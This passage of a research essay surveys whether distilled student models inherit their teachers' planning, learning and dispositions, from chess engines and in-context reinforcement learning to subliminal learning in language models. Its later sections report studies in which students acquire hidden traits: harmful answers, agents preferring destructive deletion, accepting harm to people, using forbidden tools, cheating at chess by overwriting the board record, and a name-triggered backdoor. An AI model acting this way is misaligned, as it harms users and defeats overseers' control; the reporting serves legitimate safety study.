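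Ordinary on-policy distillation can fail when the teacher is unreliable. Sriraman and colleagues trained a small transformer to add 31 numbers. Its teacher had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token, after which it produced only noise. Behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing useful, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. Two variants of NAIL, the new method, reached perfect accuracy. The main difference was that NAIL always wrote the student's most probable token, while the standard method drew tokens at random from the student's probabilities. A random slip by the student can lead to text where the teacher's advice is pure noise, which may explain the standard method's failure. On school maths problems with a very noisy teacher that got every answer wrong, only one NAIL variant learned anything.

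A student can therefore recover a better policy than the one its teacher shows, but only if the teacher's mistakes are random. Spigler's damaged teachers had fixed parameters, so they would tend to repeat the same mistakes in the same situations, and their students could not distinguish those mistakes from good moves. A teacher that has learned the wrong goal is also consistent. If it runs past the coin every time, more feedback from it will only reinforce the same behavior in the student.

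## Can a clone take over the search or the learning behind its teacher's choices?

Most of the teachers so far were fully trained networks that turned a situation into action probabilities in one step. Other teachers search or learn as they act. A chess engine plays out hundreds of possible continuations before it picks a move, and a reinforcement-learning agent still in training changes its behaviour as rewards come in. A student that acquired such a process, and not just the resulting actions, could find moves or learn tasks that appear nowhere in the teacher's record.

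### A chess network trained on its own search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that follows the methods of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* entry, its network has been a transformer since 2022. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then tries likely moves and replies on an internal board, judges the resulting positions by the network's estimates, and returns more often to moves that keep turning out well.

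The search guides play, and it also trains the network. OpenSpiel's *alpha zero*, the documentation of a re-implementation, describes the search as generating training data for the same network that guides it. In a discussion on the chess-programming forum TalkChess, one poster explains that the program writes a training sample at the end of each search, when the visit count of every move is available. Suppose the network gave a knight sacrifice a probability of 0.10, but the search spent 300 of its 400 visits on it, 80 on a rook move and 20 on the rest. The targets are then 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and training minimises

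$$L = -\sum_a p(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $p(a \mid s)$ is the share of visits that move $a$ received in position $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the network's probability for it. This is policy distillation on full probabilities, with the network plus its search as the teacher. The improved network then guides a better search, which supplies better targets.

We need not wonder whether this teacher chooses its moves for what they lead to, as we did with the CoinRun agents, because the search compares moves by the positions that follow. The student has no internal board on which to try moves and gets only one pass through its layers. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much strength such networks keep without their search:

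| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 search steps per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero's policy alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with 400 search steps per move | 2470 | 95.6% |

By the usual rating formula, Leela with search would score about 96% against its own policy without search. The policy is still strong, but we can't tell from its strength how it finds its moves. It might have learned many patterns, such as the shape of a typical knight attack, without ever considering what happens next.

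### Signs of look-ahead inside the network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined one of Leela's transformers directly. The transformer learned by supervised training on searches that an earlier model had run, so it is a student in the sense used here. It has 109 million parameters in 15 layers, and each layer has a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

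To find positions that pattern recognition alone would not solve, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. They kept 22,500 in which Leela was confident of the player's moves but a much smaller network gave none of those moves a probability above 10%. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. The sacrifice makes sense only because of the rook move, so if Leela looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its choice of the move to g6.

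Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They altered a detail of each puzzle, for example by removing a pawn, so that Leela no longer chose the right move but the small network's assessment hardly changed. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If Leela's confidence in the right move dropped, its choice depended on information held at that square.

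In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) cut the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. In each puzzle, 61 squares had no obvious role, and patching the most influential of them cut the log odds by only 0.55, or from 50% to 37%.

An attention head passes information between squares, with a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs. Jenner and colleagues next took one head in the twelfth layer and set a single weight to zero, the one that carries information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this cut the log odds by over 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. The effect was much larger than that of zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move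 between. The researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination, so the network could not work out, for example, what a rook on h4 would attack. This cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions.

Finally, they trained a probe, a simple model that takes Leela's activations as input, to predict the square where the player's second move would end. Given the destination of the first move, the probe was right 92% of the time using activations after layer 12. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters was right 15% of the time. The 92% applies to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line of play, so it does not measure how often Leela looks ahead in general. A probe can find information that a network never uses, but the patching and the cut connections show that Leela does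 use this information.

The effects were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply did not land on the square of the first move. There, the single weight in the twelfth layer mattered less than the rest of its head. Some of the findings may therefore be specific to sacrifices. The researchers also followed only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives, as a search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a follow-up on the same network, reports look-ahead of up to seven moves and signs that the network considers several lines, though this depends strongly on the position.

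### Did copying produce the look-ahead?

Leela's move probabilities and its forecast of the result share the same 15 layers, and everything Jenner and colleagues found lies in those layers. Looking ahead helps the network forecast the winner as well as match the search's preferences. Because Leela was also trained on how its teacher's games ended, which an ordinary clone never learns, the experiments can't show that copying moves was enough to produce look-ahead.

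Retraining the network without the forecast and repeating the patching would show whether the look-ahead depends on the forecast. The look-ahead would probably remain in some form, because the search's preference for the sacrifice in these puzzles also depends on the later moves, but this is a guess without that comparison.

If it survives, it supports the argument that predicting a planner well requires something like its planning. Leela's training positions vary enormously, and the small network's habits fail on the selected puzzles. Both that argument and the argument from simplicity are strongest under these conditions.

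A network that looks ahead does not always act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on puzzles that the network solves internally but then "forgets", favouring a different move in its final output. It suggests that learned priors (general expectations about which moves tend to be good) override the look-ahead. For example, a network might work out that giving up its queen wins, yet keep the queen because giving it up would lose in most training positions. Such a clone has inherited part of its teacher's method for reaching the outcome but does not always follow it.

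A network could look ahead to reach an outcome or only to predict which move a search would choose. In ordinary chess, both lead to the same moves. One could separate them by changing the rules, for example so that the player who loses all their pieces wins. A tree search with the new rules in its simulator would immediately find any wins within its reach, even if its network's estimates were misleading. The policy network receives only the board, so it would keep playing for checkmate. This would show that any aim it has is fixed in its parameters, not that it has no aim, since a grandmaster who hadn't been told about the new rules would do the same.

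### A network trained on an engine's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues instead copied a searching teacher's judgement of how good each move is. Their teacher was Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, which relies heavily on search but isn't a reinforcement-learning agent. It spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in about 530 million positions from human games, producing 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. A transformer with up to 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the best one, without playing out any continuations.

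The clone reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. In the tournament with other programs, its rating was 2299, compared with 2711 for its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues say it isn't clear whether larger networks would close the gap.

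Their study doesn't examine the network's internal workings, although Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network may also have learned to look ahead. There is one small hint of this in a comparison of networks with equal numbers of parameters. Those with two or four layers solved about half of a smaller set of puzzles, those with eight solved about 80%, and those with more than eight did little better. Extra layers might let a network carry out more steps of a calculation, but they could help for other reasons.

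The network's weaknesses are more informative about goals. It sometimes failed to finish games it had practically won. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a chance of winning, and the researchers recorded all such cases as 100%. The student therefore had no reason to prefer mate in three to mate in five. It also has no memory of its earlier moves, so it could switch from one winning plan to another, and it occasionally drew or even lost. An agent pursuing checkmate would eventually deliver it, but this network only chose moves with a high estimated chance of winning. The fault lies in the training signal, which left out the distance to mate, much as the low temperature in the Atari experiments hid which moves led to disaster. To compensate, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves once the game was clearly won, so the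 ratings include some help from search.

The student also can't account for the rule that a position occurring three times is a draw, because it receives only the current position. It makes occasional tactical blunders too, and strong players who reviewed its games found that a single blunder per game caused most of its losses to other programs. In one game it favoured a rook capture that Stockfish rated as bad, and its evaluation matched Stockfish's only a move later, when the rook was already committed.

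The reviewers also described the student's style as unlike Stockfish's. The student attacks, sacrifices pieces for long-term pressure and prefers moves that set its opponents difficult problems, even when they aren't objectively best. This works better against people than against engines. The training didn't target this style, so it presumably comes from the pattern of the student's errors. Someone who saw only the games could easily conclude that the student intends to unsettle its opponents, an intention its teacher didn't have.

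Fischer random chess comes closer to an off-distribution test. It shuffles the pieces on the back rows at the start, which removes the familiar openings but keeps the aim the same. Against other programs, the smallest transformer, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2054 at standard chess and 1539 at Fischer random. Ratings in the two games aren't strictly comparable, but the drop of about 500 points suggests that much of its skill was tied to familiar kinds of position. Chess programs that use search are less affected by the change, because they work out the consequences of their moves afresh.

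Ruoss and colleagues also compared learning Stockfish's evaluations with plain behaviour cloning of its best move. With 40 million examples each, small networks trained on the evaluations rated about 250 points higher than the clones. Matching the teacher's values had worked worst in Rusu and colleagues' Atari games, but knowing how bad each alternative is may help more in chess, where a player can't take back a bad move. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on the teacher's full move probabilities would close most of the gap.

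### Recording how an agent learns

A chess network copies a process that takes place before each move. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried to copy a much longer process, the teacher's own improvement during training. Algorithm distillation works as follows:

1. The researchers choose many tasks of the same type, such as finding a hidden goal that is in a different place each time. For every task, they train a new agent by reinforcement learning and save its whole history, from the first clumsy episode to the last, including every observation, action and reward.
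2. They cut the histories into segments that each cover several episodes, and train one transformer to predict every action in a segment from everything before it.
3. They freeze the transformer and put it in a new task with an empty context, the stretch of past events that it receives as input. Its own observations, actions and rewards gradually fill the context, and the researchers measure whether its return rises from episode to episode.

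The loss is still the cloning loss, but past rewards are now among the inputs, which they were not for Gato.

To see why the histories matter, suppose the coin in the seven-cell corridor is invisible and stays in either cell 1 or cell 7 for many episodes. A finished expert walks straight to the correct end every time, so a clone of many such experts learns to go the same way as in the last episode. In a new task the clone has to guess, and if it guesses wrong it ends up at the wall with no reward. No expert ever did that, so the clone has no example of what to do next, and going the same way again still fits everything it learned.

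The history of a learning agent does contain such failures. The agent tries the left end and gets nothing, tries the right end and gets the coin, and then goes right more and more often. To predict the agent's later moves, the transformer has to use the earlier rewards. If it learns to do this, it can guess wrong in a new corridor and still collect the coin in later episodes.

### Improvement with frozen parameters

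Laskin and colleagues tested the method in settings where an agent can't tell from a single observation what the task is. In Dark Room, it has to find an invisible goal on a nine-by-nine grid, knowing only its own position. In Dark Key-to-Door, it has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. In Watermaze, it has to find a hidden platform in a three-dimensional pool, using only camera images. A harder version of Dark Room had a 17-by-17 grid and gave only one reward per episode.

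The frozen transformer improved with practice in every environment. In the grid worlds it eventually matched RL², a network trained directly by reinforcement learning to adapt over several episodes, and in Watermaze it came within 13% of it. Laskin and colleagues also trained an identical transformer, with equally long contexts and with rewards as inputs, only on the play of fully trained experts. Its performance stayed flat or got worse, apart from a slight improvement in Dark Key-to-Door, where it sometimes happened to start beside the key.

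The two students also differed when their contexts were filled with episodes from a partly trained agent. The student of experts roughly maintained that agent's performance, but the student of learning histories kept improving until it was nearly optimal.

The student learned in fewer steps than its teachers, though the teachers reached slightly higher scores in the end. In one experiment, the researchers kept only every tenth episode of each history, so each recorded improvement was ten times as large, and the student reproduced the larger steps. As with Gato's filter, editing the record determined what the student learned.

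The method needs enough variety in its training tasks. Dark Key-to-Door has 6,561 possible combinations of key and door. Students trained on 18 or fewer did not improve when given new ones, and those trained on 1,212 or more did best. The context also had to cover two to four episodes for nearly optimal learning.

The strongest evidence for inheritance comes from a simpler task, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of ten levers. During training, rewards were concentrated on the odd-numbered levers 95% of the time, and at test on the even-numbered ones. The student that had copied UCB, a hand-written learning rule, learned the new tasks nearly as well as UCB itself, while RL² and the student of experts did not. A student that had only absorbed a preference for odd levers would have failed, as the CoinRun agents did when the coin moved.

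The student's behaviour is closer to goal pursuit than the look-ahead in chess, because the student tries something else when an action earns no reward. It also partly meets Kenton and colleagues' criterion that an agent would change its policy if its actions began to have different effects. But the student has learned to follow the reward signal in its input. In terms of the corridor example, it has not inherited a teacher's wish for coins in particular, and without the reward signal it would have nothing to improve on. A fairly simple rule, "explore until a reward appears, then go back there", might account for much of its success in Dark Room.

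*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) notes that students trained to imitate how their teacher learns tend to reproduce its inefficient behaviour too. It proposes that the transformer also learn to predict what each action will do and use those predictions to plan, because a model of the environment can be accurate even when the teacher that supplied the data explored badly.

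### Predicting the expert's action from someone else's experience

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found that a student can learn how to learn new tasks without being trained to imitate a learning algorithm. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives past interactions with a task and one situation from that task, and predicts the best action in that situation. The interactions can be poor, even random, but the training target is always the optimal action. In a new task, the transformer can start with no data, sample an action from its predicted probabilities, add the result to its data and repeat.

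On tasks with five levers, this student matched UCB and another classical method, even though its training never rewarded exploration. It explores because it draws its actions from predictions that reflect its uncertainty. When an invisible coin is in cell 1 or cell 7 and the student has no data, the best prediction gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each, so the student tries one end at random. If it finds nothing there, the only consistent prediction is the other end. Lee and colleagues prove that, after a small change to the training, a student that fits its training distribution perfectly behaves exactly like posterior sampling. This method repeatedly draws a task at random from those that still fit the data and acts as would be best in that task.

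They also give a limit on regret, the total return that the student loses over $K$ episodes compared with an optimal agent:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}] \le \tilde{O}\big(C\,H^{3/2} S \sqrt{A K}\big).$$

Here $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ is the number of situations, $A$ is the number of actions, and $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and slowly growing factors. Because the limit grows only with the square root of $K$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows. $C$ is the largest factor by which any task is more common at test than in training. If a test task never occurs in training, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer limits the loss.

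The experiments went a little further than the theorem. In a ten-by-ten Dark Room, Lee and colleagues kept 20 goals out of training. Given random interactions with an average return of 1.1, the student achieved a return of 61.5. It also handled unfamiliar dynamics in simple environments, one of the tests proposed earlier for telling a goal from a habit. In a version with three possible tasks, the student trained on expert demonstrations of two and used the same demonstrations to find a path that solved the third. This is the stitching that Song's clone seemed to lack, though in a very small environment.

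The variant most relevant to policy distillation replaced the optimal answers with the choices of PPO agents and took the interactions from those agents' training. This student did about as well as the original and better than algorithm distillation. Like the student that failed in Laskin and colleagues' comparison, it copied finished reinforcement-learning experts, but its inputs included experience from before the expert knew where the goal was. So a record of gradual improvement isn't essential, as long as the training pairs unsuccessful experience with good actions. The student adapted to new goals within a few dozen episodes, too few for PPO to make significant progress from scratch, so it didn't take over its teachers' way of learning. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) develops a general theory of such training, in which one algorithm collects the experience and another supplies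 the actions to copy.

### Larger versions and moving goals

Later researchers have mostly worked on scale. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) repeats that segments spanning several episodes are crucial, but a transformer's computation grows with the square of their length. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) uses Mamba, a different type of sequence model, for tasks with continuous movements. It reports that skipping too many episodes makes learning unstable, while skipping too few adds computation and can slow learning. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) matches or exceeds the original method with much shorter contexts. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained one model across several domains, and they call algorithm distillation a competitive alternative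 to copying experts. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with safety constraints.

In Laskin and colleagues' tests, the goal was new to the student but stayed in one place throughout each run, as it had in the training histories. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, warns that such histories may teach a model to keep relying on whatever worked before without teaching it to detect when the task has changed. It recommends keeping the parts of a history where old experience stops being valid, even if returns there are low.

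An easy way to test this would be to move the goal in Dark Room halfway through a run. A student that finds the old square empty and starts exploring again would be pursuing the reward in a fuller sense than one that keeps returning to that square. Running the same test on the original learning algorithm would show whether a failure came from the copying, because a reinforcement-learning agent that has settled on one square may also take a long time to leave it.

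## Do language models take on the dispositions of the models they are distilled from?

In most of the experiments so far, the student's training data showed the behaviour that researchers later tested for. With language models, researchers can also test whether a student inherits a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way, that its training data never show.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

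In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano in a standing instruction that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Its answers contained only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these answers and asked the copy for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training.

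Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that have no apparent connection with the trait. They found similar shifts for all ten animals and trees in their main experiment. Students showed no comparable shift when their teacher lacked the instruction or preferred a different animal. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so much of the signal is in their order. The model's answers about animals did not change when the researchers put the same lists into its prompt instead of training it on them.

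Students can also inherit broader dispositions than a favourite animal. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to write insecure code also makes it give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Cloud and colleagues had such a model write numbers and trained a copy of the original GPT-4.1 on them. The student gave harmful answers to neutral prompts, such as "hey I feel bored", almost 10% of the time. The rate was 0% for the original model and less than 1% for students of two harmless teachers with similar training. When the training data were the harmful teacher's correct solutions to school maths problems, the rate was about 8%.

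### Why the base model matters

A student model trained on a teacher's number lists usually picks up the teacher's trait only if both started from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues tried several pairs of different models, and the students did not reliably pick up their teachers' preferences. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other and reportedly started from the same parameters.

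Cloud and colleagues offer a proof that helps to explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start as the same network, whose output on input $x$ is $f(x)$. Training moves the teacher's parameters by a small step $\varepsilon\Delta_T$. This changes its output on every input, including inputs that have nothing to do with that training, by about $\varepsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta_T$, where $\nabla f(x)$ lists how strongly the output responds to each parameter. The student then takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. If $\Delta_S$ is the direction of that step, then to a first approximation

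$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta_T)^2\big].$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. It moves closer unless training left the teacher's outputs on those inputs unchanged. If the teacher's step reduced some loss, a small step by the student also reduces that loss, even though the student never trained on it. The full proof covers networks with many outputs and the cross-entropy loss that language models use.

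A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Both start at zero. The model's output on number prompts is $a$, and its tendency to say "owl" is $a+b$. A little training towards owls moves the teacher to $a=b=0.1$, so its tendency to say "owl" becomes 0.2 and its output on number prompts becomes 0.1. A student that starts from the same model and copies the number output moves $a$ to 0.1 and leaves $b$ at zero. Its tendency to say "owl" is now 0.1, half the teacher's. A student from another base model might use a third parameter, $c$, for number prompts. Copying would then change $c$ and have no effect on its tendency to say "owl".

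The proof covers a single small step towards the teacher's full outputs, whereas the experiments used many steps on sampled text. Cloud and colleagues say the precise conditions for subliminal learning remain an open question. They also tested the idea in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, to which they added 50 extra outputs that meant nothing. They trained the teacher on digits and trained the student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student learned to recognise digits with high accuracy if it started from the teacher's initial parameters. With different starting parameters, it learned to do so only if it had first been trained to imitate the teacher's extra outputs as they were before the teacher's training, and the effect was weaker. In one such test with only three extra outputs, accuracy levelled off at about 37%, compared with 10% for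 guessing.

The proof covers any teacher loss that is a differentiable function of the parameters, which usually includes the negative expected return of a policy that draws its actions at random. So if a teacher takes one small reinforcement-learning step that raises its return, a student that starts from the same parameters and copies the teacher on unrelated text should also earn slightly more return in the teacher's task. This is an inference, as Cloud and colleagues did not test teachers trained by reinforcement learning. A higher return also would not show whether the student pursues the reward or has only picked up some of the habits that earn it.

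Rusu and colleagues' Atari students and Lyle and colleagues' Procgen students began with fresh parameters, so the proof doesn't apply to them. The proof is more relevant to language models, because developers often distil into a model related to the teacher, as in the successful run that Cui and colleagues studied.

### An agent that deletes things

A language model that can use tools has dispositions about what to do as well as what to say. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 150 tasks where deletion is the right answer, such as handling an account that posts automated spam. This teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks, such as recording test results in a log. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on those plans, none of which contained a destructive action.

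Dang and colleagues tested the students on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. The agent could choose from four destructive tools and ten others, such as tools for archiving a file or flagging it for review. The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The rate varied widely across three training runs with different random seeds, which gave 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%. These results show that a student can acquire a trait even when examples that openly express it have been removed.

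In this test the agent only wrote a plan, and nothing ran. Dang and colleagues also built a multi-turn environment in which the agent makes up to eight tool calls. Each call takes effect, and looking up information carries no penalty. The results in both settings, for students of two control teachers as well, were:

| Agent | Destructive action first, plan only | Destructive action first, multi-turn | Multi-turn episodes that ended in destruction |
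|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The format-matched teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the deleting teacher, written in the same way, but with a reversible action in place of every destructive one. Comparing the two teachers' students separates the effect of the deletion bias from the effect of copying a fine-tuned model.

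The student of the teacher trained on random tasks also chose destructive actions in 16.4% of the plan-only trials, although its teacher had no bias towards deletion. Dang and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned teachers write short plans that immediately commit to one action, and students that copy this style sometimes commit to a destructive one. When the agents could investigate before acting, both control students' first actions were close to those of the untrained model, while the deleting teacher's student still chose a destructive action first in about a quarter of episodes. Its rate was 20 percentage points higher than the format-matched student's, which is a better estimate of the inherited trait than the headline gap between 35.5% and 1.2%.

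The trait isn't visible in the choices that the student copied. In its harmless plans, the deleting teacher chose slightly less consequential actions than the format-matched teacher, so a student that learned only the action statistics of those plans would have become more cautious. Dang and colleagues could not find out what carried the trait. They suggest that nothing specific may carry it, because distillation moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and models with similar parameters may share behaviour that never appears in the training text.

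The students seem to have acquired a habit, a new default for unclear cases. When the instructions explicitly forbade destruction, they almost always complied, taking destructive actions in 0% to 3% of trials in nearly every condition and 14.1% in one. An agent that pursued destruction as a goal would look for another way to achieve it when the usual tools were missing, for example by overwriting a file with blanks. Dang and colleagues didn't take the deletion tools away, so their results can't rule out that the students had such a goal, but nothing in them suggests it.

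Dang and colleagues also trained a student from a different model family, Qwen, on the Llama teacher's plans. It chose destructive actions first in 25.5% of trials, compared with 16.2% for Qwen without this training, but one of the three runs gave only 3.6%. This pair had no format-matched control, so the small gap could come from the style of the plans. In a more realistic test with real shell commands, the student made the unsafe choice first in 2 of 26 tasks, which they say can't be distinguished from noise.

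### Correct answers from opposite teachers

There is stronger evidence that dispositions can pass between different base models when the training data are ordinary prose. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one towards decisions that accept harm to people and the other towards decisions that avoid it. Both copies then answered thousands of science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, so the students learned from correct answers to the same questions.

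They measured the disposition with ManagerBench, which has a model act as an operational agent and choose between advancing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The table shows how often the teachers and two of their students avoided the harm. Of the students, Granite-4.1-8B comes from a different developer, and Qwen2.5-7B is an older, smaller model from the teacher's series.

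| Teacher | Teacher itself | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to accept harm | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Unmodified | 50.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Trained to avoid harm | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% |

The two teachers, trained in opposite directions, differ by 31 points, and their students differ by 28 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 23 for Granite. The students therefore reproduced most of the difference, although the training answers had nothing to do with harm. Comparing the two sets of students also controls for the effects of the answers' format and of distillation in general, which should be the same for both. The two-teacher experiment in CoinRun would make the same comparison.

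A third student, Ministral-8B, showed a smaller gap. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, transfer was weaker, and Granite's three students hardly differed from one another. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

Cloud and colleagues' number lists usually failed to carry a trait between different base models, but sentences offer more ways to carry information. Tang and Yen looked for positions in the answers where the opposite teacher would most likely have written a different word. These made up about 2% of positions and often involved ordinary words, such as "spread", "how" and "rather" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold", "outcome" and "held" for the harm-avoiding teacher. Leaving these positions out of the training loss cut the gap from 28 points to 20 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23 to 10 for Granite. Leaving out the same number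 of random positions didn't reduce it. When another model paraphrased all the answers before training, the two teachers' students still differed, so the signal doesn't depend entirely on the exact wording.

The disposition also passed through on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. Students scored by the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less often than those scored by the harm-avoiding one, by 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Granite. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harm-avoiding teacher gave almost the same result as the unmodified teacher (35.8% and 35.5%), so only the acceptance of harm clearly transferred. Cui and colleagues studied a failed run in which a student trained on scores took on its teacher's preferences but not its behaviour.

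Tolerance of harm is closer to a goal than a preference for deleting is, because it affects how an agent weighs outcomes against each other. But two of Tang and Yen's results suggest that their students may have acquired something shallower. The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became less willing than the untrained models to take the practical option when only property was at risk, so they may have learned to avoid risky-sounding options in general. And the teachers' dispositions had no consistent effect on how often the students refused harmful requests.

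Tang and Yen also used a test in which the approved way of completing a task keeps failing and a forbidden tool is available. When the tool had a harmful-sounding name, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose it more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher. The results were less consistent when the tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though its described consequences were the same. An agent that weighed only the consequences would treat the two versions alike, so the students seem to respond partly to words associated with harm.

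Further training made the students less tolerant of harm but did not remove the teacher's influence. After Tang and Yen trained two Qwen2.5-7B students to prefer safer answers, the student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 39% of cases, compared with 52% for the student of the unmodified teacher.

### Cheating to win at chess

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a disposition that involves reaching an outcome. They used a chess environment in which a language model plays against an engine that it can beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board position. Their teacher was Qwen3.6-27B with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's activations at one layer. They found the vector with an evolutionary search that favoured more wins and more severe cheating. The steered teacher tried to cheat in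 nearly every episode and won 90.6% of its games.

The teacher then continued number lists, as in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. Fresh copies of Qwen3.6-27B learned to match its probabilities for each part of 100,000 answers. Afterwards, the researchers put them in the chess environment with the usual instructions:

| Model | Episodes with attempted or successful cheating |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B without this training | 10.9% |
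| Students of the unsteered model or of models with random vectors | at most 7.3% |
| Students of the cheating teacher | 58.3% |

The random vectors were as strong as the cheating vector, so the result isn't just a side effect of steering a model or training it on numbers. The three students of the cheating teacher tried to cheat in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50% of episodes, a much narrower spread than among Dang and colleagues' students. Each rate is still a rough estimate because it comes from only 64 episodes.

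The students won 43.2% of their games, so about three-quarters of the episodes in which they cheated ended in a win. Winning takes several steps, and a list of numbers can't have taught the students how to tamper with a chess game, so they must have used abilities that the base model already had. The untrained model sometimes cheated too, which means the students only had to become more willing to cheat.

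This is closer to goal pursuit than a preference for deleting is, because the students used their abilities to bring about a result. But it isn't clear which result they were pursuing. The search for the vector rewarded both winning and cheating, and in this environment a player can't win without cheating. A student that pursues winning, one disposed to tamper with files and one disposed to ignore rules could all behave the same way. Testing the students against an opponent weak enough to beat fairly would help distinguish these explanations, because a student that pursued only winning would have less reason to cheat. Another test would be to protect the file the student usually overwrites and see whether it finds another way to win.

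Dubiński and colleagues also found that more complicated traits can pass through unrelated text. They fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French only when the prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on its number lists. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the others. The rate was 20.2% for women's names that the teacher had not trained on. A student can therefore inherit both a behaviour and the condition that triggers it, which matters because goals often affect behaviour only in certain situations. Dang and colleagues trained students on a teacher that deleted things only after a trigger phrase, and the students did not inherit this behaviour. But that teacher had not learned its rule very strongly, and its students learned from recorded plans rather than the teacher's probabilities.

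Skills can also pass from teacher to student. In another experiment, a teacher learned to count letters in a list of words, and its students trained on its answers to unrelated instructions. The students' accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student of the model without the counting training scored 26.6%. A student from a different model family, trained on similar data, didn't improve. In the hardest case, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which no model could have seen in earlier training. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities, while the predictions of a student trained on sampled text, as in behaviour cloning, explained none of the variation.

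### Cheating that nobody installed

The researchers chose all of these traits. They installed a liking for owls with an instruction, a preference for deleting with 150 examples, tolerance of harm with 22 scenarios, and cheating at chess with a search that rewarded it. Cloud and colleagues also knew in advance that training on insecure code would produce harmful answers as a side effect. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, produces dispositions that its designers may not have intended, such as the CoinRun agents' tendency to run to the right. In language models, the best-known example is reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task.

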